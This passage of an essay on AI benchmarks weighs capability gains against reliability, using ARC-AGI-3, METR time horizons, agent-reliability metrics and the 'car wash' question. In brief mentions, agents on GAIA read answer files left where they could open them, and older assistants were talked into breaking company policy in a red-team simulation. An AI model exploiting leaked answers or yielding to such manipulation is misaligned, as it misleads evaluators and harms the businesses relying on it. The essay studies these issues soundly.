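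The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. The 99.9% that OpenAI claims came from the Provider Adapter. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but with the adapter it scored above 98% at both levels.

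Constantin's (2026) sceptical headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is half right. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two harness features, retained reasoning and condensed context. They raised Sol's score from 7.8% to only 38.3% (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*), so a harness of this kind doesn't produce a score of 99.9% by itself.

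A fair comparison tests both models in the same set-up. From Sol to Astra, the gain is about 55 points in the Standard harness and about 62 with retained reasoning, although OpenAI itself ran the retained-reasoning test of Sol. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% gives a gain of 92 points, which is wrong because it mixes the two set-ups. The objection about set-ups therefore holds against many individual headlines, but the improvement is large in either harness.

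Some harnesses do spoil the test. Using a harness that people had written by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports them along with the cost.

A stronger worry is that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Fable-class models had scored only around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, yet Claude Fable 5 tied with Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. The Chinese model Kimi K3 tied with them too. When a game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning's results suggest that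 the jump on ARC-AGI-3 overstates how much better Opus 5 had become at new puzzles in general, though they can't establish what Anthropic trained it on.

By November, the test could show little further progress. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports a score of 100% for OpenAI's next model, along with complaints from its users. The gain over the earlier 99.9% was a tenth of a point, but 100% is the maximum, so a model twice as capable would have scored the same.

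### Broken questions and leaked answers

Lovely's main evidence about programming came from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. By the time he wrote, the top score had risen in a year from 4.4% to about 72%, achieved by OpenAI's o3. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress in coding. Its staff had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

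These two defects push scores in opposite directions, though people tend to cite them together. The faulty tests affect at least 82 problems, about a sixth of the set, and make models look worse than they are, so they can't have produced a rise from 4.4% to 72%. Leaked answers could have contributed to that rise, and they make small gains near the top of the scale almost worthless as evidence.

The remedy for leaks is to write new questions. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because both models might have read about the older flaws, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026, which should be too recent for Astra to have learned about in training. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to a blog post by the Italian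 software company Noze.

The drop from 100% to 39% is a strong reason to distrust the first score as a measure of what Astra can do to an unfamiliar program. The drop alone isn't evidence about the pace of progress, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. Comparing Astra with an older model on the same new questions would be more useful for judging that pace.

Flawed tests are therefore a good reason to doubt precise scores, especially very high ones on old public benchmarks. They are a much weaker reason to doubt the overall trend, unless test leaks have grown worse on dozens of benchmarks at about the same rate.

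### Three disappointments

If the trend is this strong, most reports that AI has stalled should have been wrong. Three such reports from the summer of 2025 were unusually influential, and they were wrong in different ways.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users found it underwhelming. On the first day, a fault in the part of ChatGPT that decides which model should answer made it seem worse. OpenAI soon restored an older model that people missed. Five days after the launch, The New Yorker published "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", an essay in which the computer scientist Cal Newport treated GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress in language models had stalled.

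GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, almost exactly the 150.1 that the trend line gives for its release date. That comparison is slightly circular, because GPT-5 and its successors helped to determine the line. But a line fitted only to the five earlier record-holders among the reasoning models, from o1-mini to o3-pro, predicts about 150.5, so the close match doesn't depend on including GPT-5 or later models.

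The same table suggests why an average result felt like a failure. GPT-5 was 24 points better than GPT-4, its predecessor by name, but only 2.5 points better than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement gradually, in models with other names.

Newport's reading looked plausible until December. GPT-5 Pro, which set the next record in October, added only 0.3 points and was near the bottom of the range that Epoch's line allows. By 11 December GPT-5.2 Pro had brought the frontier back to the line, and it has stayed close since. Newport had a stronger case when he argued that companies had turned from building ever larger models to refining them by other means, but those refinements improved the models a great deal.

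The 95% figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project. Fortune reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing, and other outlets linked the report to a fall in technology shares that week. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. They described their numbers as only directionally accurate because they were based on interviews rather than company accounts.

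The headline also used the wrong denominator. The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a marked, lasting effect. The other 95% therefore includes companies that never tried such a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded, which is modest but well above 5%. The report also found that employees at most of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, and a company's financial records would be unlikely to attribute the benefit to AI.

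Two months later, about three-quarters of business leaders in a survey from the Wharton business school reported a positive return on generative AI. Leaders who chose to buy a tool aren't neutral judges of it, so the survey doesn't refute the MIT report, but it does show how much the answer depends on what counts as a return and who is asked. *The GenAI Divide* also measured how well companies used AI at one time, so it had no bearing on whether the models were improving.

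**METR's trial of software developers** was the best research of the three. METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. It decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

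METR had warned against treating the result as proof that AI doesn't help programmers, because the developers in the trial knew their projects unusually well and the tools dated from early 2025. Many people cited it that way anyway. In February 2026 METR published results from a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

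METR didn't trust those numbers either, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time, which would make its estimate too low. The original finding still stands for the tools and people that METR tested. It also showed that users can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time, and no later model has overturned that. This should make anyone cautious about enthusiastic testimonials, including those in company surveys.

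### From test scores to useful work

The strongest objection to this view is that higher benchmark scores may not make AI more useful in real work. Scores had risen quickly before METR's first trial, yet skilled people in the trial got slower when they used the new tools. Defenders of the trend have responded with evidence from real work, but the results are mixed.

Their most impressive example is no longer credible. A paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that scientists with AI help discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Lovely called it groundbreaking. In May 2025 MIT announced that after a confidential review it wanted the paper "withdrawn from public discourse", and Lovely added a notice to his article. CFG's FAQ still cites the study as evidence that AI's progress extends beyond tests. Believers in rapid progress can be too quick to trust a surprising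 number that suits their argument, just as sceptics can.

CFG's other examples are better, but some of them don't bear on the trend. In one study, doctors alone diagnosed 74% of written cases correctly, doctors with AI 76%, and the AI alone 90%. But written cases are a kind of test, since somebody has already decided which facts to include. The doctors also gained almost nothing from using the AI. In a large trial of cancer screening, AI raised the detection rate by 29% without increasing false alarms. That is a real benefit to patients, but it came from a system built to read medical images, so it is little evidence of how fast general models like Astra are improving.

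More recent tests are designed to resemble a job more closely, and models score much lower on them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* asks agents to go through a client's records, notice problems the client has missed and prepare tax work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met 95% of the grading criteria in only 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.8%. Surge AI sells data for training and testing models, so it has some interest in a test that current models fail. Under the 95% threshold, work that needs one correction also counts the same as useless work, though a tax adviser might reasonably treat them the same.

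An index of general capability can keep rising even when the newest model is a worse choice for a given person's work. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 but does less than half as well as Sonnet 5.5 at tax work. Zvi respects Astra's intelligence, but he writes in *AI #197* that he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5, which was released two months earlier.

Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and has a benchmark for such work, GDPval. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% score when it launched Astra but reported no GDPval result. There may be an innocent reason, but readers learned less about economic effects from the launch than the headline score suggested.

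AI may still be improving quickly at office work. The tax scores, like the "December" video, reflect a single moment, and they can't be used to measure the pace of improvement until Surge AI gives the same tasks to the next generation of models. But they do show that a steep rise on a capability index doesn't mean a model can already do the job.

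## The view that capability and reliability are separate questions

On a third view, both kinds of AI news can be accurate, because record scores mostly measure capability and embarrassing errors mostly reveal unreliability. The relative importance of capability and reliability depends on what happens after a mistake. Claude could have made hundreds of false starts on the Riemann hypothesis without doing any harm, because Lean would have rejected them, but a single mistaken email misled Laura Mack.

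Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have worked together at Princeton University, hold the best-known version of this view. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. They write that to "view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025), but they see unreliable products as one obstacle between a more capable model and a changed economy. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan gives the "capability-reliability gap" as one reason why testing a model doesn't establish whether products built on it are useful. Another reason is that the test may not resemble the job. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work isn't answering exam questions.

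People who hold this view can still think AI is progressing quickly. Kirgis (2026), who works with Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton, argues in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that AI's practical influence has sped up dramatically. He ran a customer-service simulation in which a second model tried to talk the assistant into breaking company policy. Older models gave in easily, but the four newest never did. He also found that models still behaved inconsistently when repeating a task. He thinks AI can change the world by becoming less stupid, without getting any smarter.

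### Uneven across tasks

Researchers at Google DeepMind want developers to publish a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, would compare the model's score x on each task with the average human score μ and the spread of human scores σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. In their example they limit z to between -3 and 3, so that one skill far above human level can't dominate. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all tasks. It is zero for a model that beats people by the same margin at everything, and also for one that is equally bad at everything.

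Their worked example uses one mathematics contest and one set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did better on both, with 2.29 and 0.47, and its index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to establish that Google's models are becoming more even, and the researchers offer the numbers only as an illustration. The scores also depend on which people the model is compared with. The researchers compared it with expert contestants in mathematics but not on the puzzles, and its mathematics score would probably have hit the cap if they had used ordinary adults.

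A profile like this would help someone decide which jobs to give a model. But because each entry is an average, the profile wouldn't show whether the model gets the same job right one day and wrong the next.

### At least once, or every time

Suppose a model has a chance p of completing a task on any one attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which testers call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is p^k, which they call pass^k. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* gives an example with p at 80% and four attempts. The model succeeds at least once 99.8% of the time but succeeds all four times only 41% of the time.

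Pass@k is the right measure when answers are easy to check, as with a proof in Lean, because a user can discard the failures and keep the success. When each attempt takes effect immediately, as with a refund or an email to a tenant, pass^k is better. Most benchmarks report only the average success rate on one attempt. According to Arachne, the same is true of the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index uses each model's best result on every test.

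The same arithmetic applies to long jobs in which every step has to go right. Kirgis calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless", because an agent that has to do three such tasks in a row will complete all of them only 12.5% of the time. With an 80% success rate per task, it would complete all three 51% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. To finish 99% of these 100-step jobs without an error, it would need to get 99.99% of its steps right.

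These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Both assumptions can be badly wrong. An agent that noticed and repaired nine in ten of its own mistakes would raise its effective success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, and would finish the 100 steps about 90% of the time. So the 37% illustrates how errors can add up over a long chain of unchecked steps, but it doesn't predict how any particular agent will perform.

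One of Arachne's examples from mid-2026 shows why it matters whether a model's errors are concentrated in particular tasks. On τ-bench Banking, a test of customer support, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% of single attempts, and it succeeded in all four of four attempts on about 21% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been only 2%. More than half of its single-attempt score came from tasks it got right every time, and a bank that knew which tasks those were could use it for them.

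On TaxBench, GPT-5.5 Pro answered about 78% of questions correctly on one attempt and 29% correctly on all five attempts. The second figure is 0.78 to the fifth power, the lowest value that a 78% average allows. A real test would reach it only if all the questions were equally hard for the model, so that its errors could appear anywhere. The 29% may come from a calculation based on the average instead of a count of the questions that the model got right five times, in which case it adds no information about consistency.

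### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reliability directly. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry think about reliability, and from this identified four dimensions of it, which they split into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
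|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Mostly high, but rewording still throws some models off |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Better average confidence, but uneven progress at telling successes from failures |
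| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Far fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, opens files and reasons over several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

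Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, renamed data fields, and made the agent's tools fail with 20% probability. Afterwards, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the 15 agents accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The tracker reports safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

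Those two ranges make the lag look bigger than it is. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so a third of the score had little room to rise. It's also fairer to compare how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. From the worst agent to the best, the error rate falls from 83.3% to 20%, a factor of 4.2, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Accuracy still improves more by this measure, but the gap is much smaller.

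The consistency score needs care because it can be as high for an agent that usually fails as for one that usually succeeds. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.36 for one that succeeds in four runs out of five. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives an outcome consistency of 0.84 to both the least accurate agent, with a success rate of 12.9%, and the most accurate, with a success rate of 79.2%.

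The formula implies that, for both agents, two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 10% of the time. But the most accurate agent succeeded in both runs about 74% of the time, and the least accurate did so about 8% of the time. That is a large improvement for anyone who needs a task done right twice, yet the two agents have the same outcome consistency.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan intended this. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, they explain that accuracy concerns how often agents fail and reliability concerns how they fail. The distinction is useful because a company can work around an agent that always fails at the same known tasks. So the study is good evidence that failures haven't become much more orderly, but it isn't evidence that agents are hardly more dependable than they were in 2024.

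Some outdated figures from this research still circulate. The blog post put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but its formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The corrected scores, across both benchmarks, run from 0.55 to 0.87. Kirgis's chart of consistency staying flat as accuracy rose also predates the correction. The researchers later found that agents could access the answers to some GAIA tasks, in one case because a file containing them was in a folder the agent could open. They closed those loopholes, added newer models, and found the same general lag.

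The findings are also limited because the researchers used one software set-up per benchmark, relied on GPT-4o to judge safety violations, and tested customer service with only 26 airline tasks.

### How far the 80% horizon lags

METR's time horizons are closer to what a user wants to know because they are based on how often a model succeeds and are reported at two success rates, 50% and 80%. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The 50% horizon gets most of the attention, but Kirgis always switches METR's chart to the 80% version.

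| Model | METR's task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Older | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Older | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | Newer | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

All of these are METR's estimates, and tdo (2025) relays the GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform*. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Someone comparing those two models in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that capability was improving rapidly but reliability was not.

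That conclusion is hard to defend after Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was nearly seven times as long as that of Opus 4.5. METR had changed its task suite in between, but the change probably accounts for little of the gain. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

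Errors in the human times could matter more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even two such errors in opposite directions would create only a 5.3-fold difference. Fithian's finding that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes are about equally hard for AI doesn't explain the jump either, because almost all of the jump is above thirty minutes.

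The table doesn't show whether the gap between the two horizons is closing. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was almost eleven times the 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview the ratio is at least five, but it could be much higher, because METR warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If the true 50% horizon was 33 hours, the gap hadn't narrowed.

In January, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon on the newer suite at 3 hours 34 minutes, before a correction that cut recent models' figures by up to a fifth. That is close to the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview. The best model of August 2025 therefore completed tasks of about that length half the time, and about seven months later a leading model completed them four times in five. This compares only two models, and the lag at stricter standards could be much longer.

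How much longer is unknown. If Opus 4.5's curve kept its shape up to a 99% success rate, the horizon there would be about seven seconds. METR's data can't support an estimate that precise, but the calculation shows how quickly a long horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises.

The horizons also give reason to doubt that capability and reliability are separate. A long task is a series of shorter ones, so a model can't improve at long tasks without making fewer mistakes or recovering from more of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If errors came at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the 50% horizon would require halving that rate.

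Errors don't occur at a constant rate, though. If they did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. Some fairly short tasks must have been hard for reasons other than their length, as one would expect from a jagged profile. The 80% horizon therefore reflects both random errors and missing abilities.

METR's newest results include some failures that look like missing ability. In November it added much longer tasks, and some that require judgment instead of having an answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Running a model again would help if it sometimes produced a good design, but here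 every design was useless, so consistency isn't the problem. Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test and said the result didn't surprise him.

### Errors too rare to catch

A more reliable system may be harder to supervise. People have little reason to check a tool that is nearly always right, so its few errors can pass unnoticed. Morris and colleagues add that users who see a model excel at a hard task may overestimate its weakest abilities. They link this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

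The evidence on how people check AI output is mostly indirect. Arachne cites a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of agents in real business use took at most ten steps before a person intervened, so it's plain that many companies don't trust agents to work alone for long. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which the most common worry was unreliability, including the burden of checking. Neither result shows how many errors people catch. Education Scotland evidently didn't check its references at all, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

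Suppose 10% of a system's outputs contain an error and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors, so 1% of all outputs are wrong and go unnoticed. If the error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer becomes complacent, the reviewer would have to stop checking altogether for that figure to remain at 1%. It could rise only if the reviewer had been catching more than nine in ten errors before. A more realistic danger is that people respond to a better system by giving it more work, or work in which errors do more harm.

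Reviewers could concentrate on the risky outputs if agents were less confident when they were likely to be wrong. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues took pairs of tasks, one the agent had completed and one it had failed, and counted how often it was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its mistakes. Another agent, with an accuracy of 68.5%, scored 0.80, which suggests that an agent can be highly accurate and still have confidence levels that help identify its mistakes.

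Even if a model's confidence is accurate on average, it may not help a reviewer find the errors. Kirgis reports that recent models are no longer overconfident and that GPT-5.4 is now underconfident, giving 25% confidence for answers that were right 75% of the time. A model that was 80% confident in every answer, and right 80% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

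Agents are also bad at noticing when they lack information. Human-in-Loop-Bench, another of Arachne's examples, removes a necessary detail from a programming or database task and tests whether the agent asks for it. When the test came out, models solved 75% to 89% of the complete tasks within three attempts, but only 4% to 24% of the incomplete ones. The slightly vague instructions people ordinarily give when they delegate work are much closer to the incomplete tasks.

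### Data that would measure the lag

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that an agent working alone on something important would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its errors stopped mattering. Current tests are too small to confirm such rates. To be 95% sure that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. To be equally sure that it fails less than once in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. The researchers' main τ-bench runs total 130 attempts per agent.

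They also admit that reliability might be improving quickly in absolute terms. A straight line through their early results reaches 100% in three years. They don't believe this projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Testing several more generations of models on the same tasks would show whether they are right. If they are, the shortfall from 100% should shrink by a similar proportion each year, so the absolute gains should get smaller.

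Records of real work would be even more valuable. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that holds up, the lag in real jobs is longer than the roughly seven months on METR's tasks. But staff tend to give harder jobs to better models, which could make their progress look slower than it is. OpenAI could rule this out by running each new model many times on the same random sample of past jobs.

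That would still leave out the people who check the work. Measuring how many errors they miss requires planting known errors among the outputs they review, and repeating the test as errors become rarer.

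## What one simple mistake can show: the car wash question

In February 2026, people around the world began telling chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and asking, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Most chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Such a mistake could mean that the model can't work out that the car has to make the trip, as Mitchell and Marcus might expect, or that it can but often fails to. The car wash question is a good case for telling these explanations apart because several people later tested it under known conditions.

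### From a screenshot to a test of 53 models

The question was already popular on X by 13 February. That day, the Taiwanese news site ETtoday published *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), which reported that a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer had gone viral. One of ChatGPT's arguments for walking was that the car might get dirty on the way. When a Taiwanese influencer repeated the question, ChatGPT again advised walking, but Gemini recommended driving and asked whether the plan was to wash the car by telekinesis. Some users said their ChatGPT had answered correctly.

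Two days later a Mastodon user called Kévin posted that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all recommended walking. Later papers treat his post as the origin of the question, although the Taiwanese report is older. His post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. By 19 February, according to Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi*, users were asking one chatbot after another the question and sharing screenshots of the answers.

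Opper, a start-up that gives customers access to many AI models through one service, published a more careful test the same day. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes how the company asked 53 models the question with default settings and no other instructions. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 models chose driving. Opper then asked every model ten more times:

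| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |

The models did about as well in the later runs as in the first. They answered correctly in 106 of the 530 later runs, or 20%, compared with 21% on the first run. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition. Fewer models did pass, but that was because Opper now required ten right answers instead of one. Opper sells a tool for giving models better context, which the post recommends as a remedy, so the company benefits if models look unreliable. But it published the data from every run, so anyone can check its figures.

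The results are a poor guide to general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and rather old model, was right every time, while GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5, was never right. OpenAI's best models were improving on Epoch's index in late 2025, but someone who judged OpenAI by this question alone would conclude that the company's models got worse.

Some people also got the question wrong. Opper had the survey company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose driving. The other 2,850 or so probably know what a car wash is for, but they may have answered in a hurry or assumed that the car was already there. The forced choice gave neither people nor models a way to ask where the car was.

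Some of these details changed as the story spread. Mynavi News' *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026) gave GPT-5's failure rate, 30%, as its success rate. In Romania, Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială* stated that the models had not faced a forced choice.

### What one wrong answer is worth

Consider two hypotheses about a model that has just recommended walking. Under the first, the ability is absent and the model always answers wrongly. Under the second, the ability is present, but the short distance overrides it 30% of the time, which was GPT-5's failure rate. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the ability is absent after one wrong answer:

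(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

One wrong answer raises the probability that the model always gets the question wrong from 50% to 77%, which is a real change but far from proof. Seven right answers in ten runs would then reduce that probability to zero, because a model that always gets the question wrong can't produce any right answers.

Opper's data show that one run can be quite informative. Of the 42 models that failed the first run, 32 (76%) also failed all ten later runs. The close match with the calculation is a coincidence, since the models' real failure rates varied widely. Models that passed the first run got 75% of their later runs right, compared with 6% for models that failed it.

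A screenshot on social media is much weaker evidence because people choose which answers to post. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model the question and only those who get a wrong answer post it. If the model lacks the ability, there will be 1,000 screenshots. If it fails 30% of the time, there will be about 300. Someone who sees one would probably have seen one in either case, so the odds should stay close to even. Even a model that fails 1% of the time would produce about ten screenshots, and one of those could go viral.

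Nobody knows how many people asked the question, so the number of screenshots doesn't show how often the model fails. Many wrong answers could mean that the model nearly always fails or just that many people asked. The most useful detail in the Taiwanese report was therefore that some users had got the right answer from ChatGPT. That is better evidence of whether ChatGPT could ever get the question right than another hundred wrong answers would have been, though the users may have had different versions.

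Impressive successes need the same care. If a model completes a task 1% of the time and its developer tries 300 times, the developer has a 95% chance of getting at least one success to show in a demonstration. A viewer who doesn't know about the other attempts could easily overestimate the model's reliability.

A selected success is weaker evidence of *capability* when the model could easily have succeeded without the ability. With only two options, a guesser is right half the time and would get exactly seven out of ten right 12% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 70% would do so 27% of the time. Seven right answers therefore rule out "always wrong" but are only weak evidence against guessing.

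A model can also choose the right option for a bad reason. On its first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking each time.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is different because nobody could reach it by guessing. Even if Claude and Alpöge had discarded a thousand failed attempts, the proof would still be strong evidence of mathematical capability, though it wouldn't show how often they could produce another.

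### The same model with a different prompt

The calculation depended on the assumption that a model with the ability would fail 30% of the time. If the short distance led such a model to the wrong answer 99% of the time, it would fail ten runs in a row about 90% of the time. So the 33 models in Opper's test that never answered correctly may still have the ability. Changing the prompt to draw out the ability, without giving away the answer, is a more efficient way to find out than repeating the same question.

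Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 33, using a distance of 100 metres. With no added instructions, the model was wrong in all 20 trials. Jo then told it, without mentioning cars, to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before giving advice, and it got 17 out of 20 right. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

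Adding facts helped less. When the prompt included the car's model and its location in the driveway, but didn't ask for the task, Sonnet 4.5 was right in only 6 of 20 trials. A lack of information therefore probably doesn't explain most of its mistakes. In the 20 trials without added instructions, it also corrected itself 19 times after Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, though that question nearly states the answer.

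Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), produced the opposite result. Jo gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same short prompt, and it was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then put the same reasoning steps inside the prompt of more than 60 lines used by InterviewMate, a job-interview coaching product. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

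Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one response outside the main trials, the model first recommended walking, then worked out that the user had to drive. But in the trials where it scored zero, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so answering too early may not be the whole explanation. The prompt also made the model play a job candidate and kept most answers to between 30 and 60 words.

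Both studies are small and cover one question and one family of models. The second didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the reasoning steps, so the model may have been able to score 100 out of 100 without them. Still, the failures inside InterviewMate clearly didn't come from a lack of ability, because the same model answered perfectly elsewhere. A company's chatbot may run on a prompt at least as long as InterviewMate's, so a mistake it makes could have a similar cause.

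### Questions chosen because models fail them

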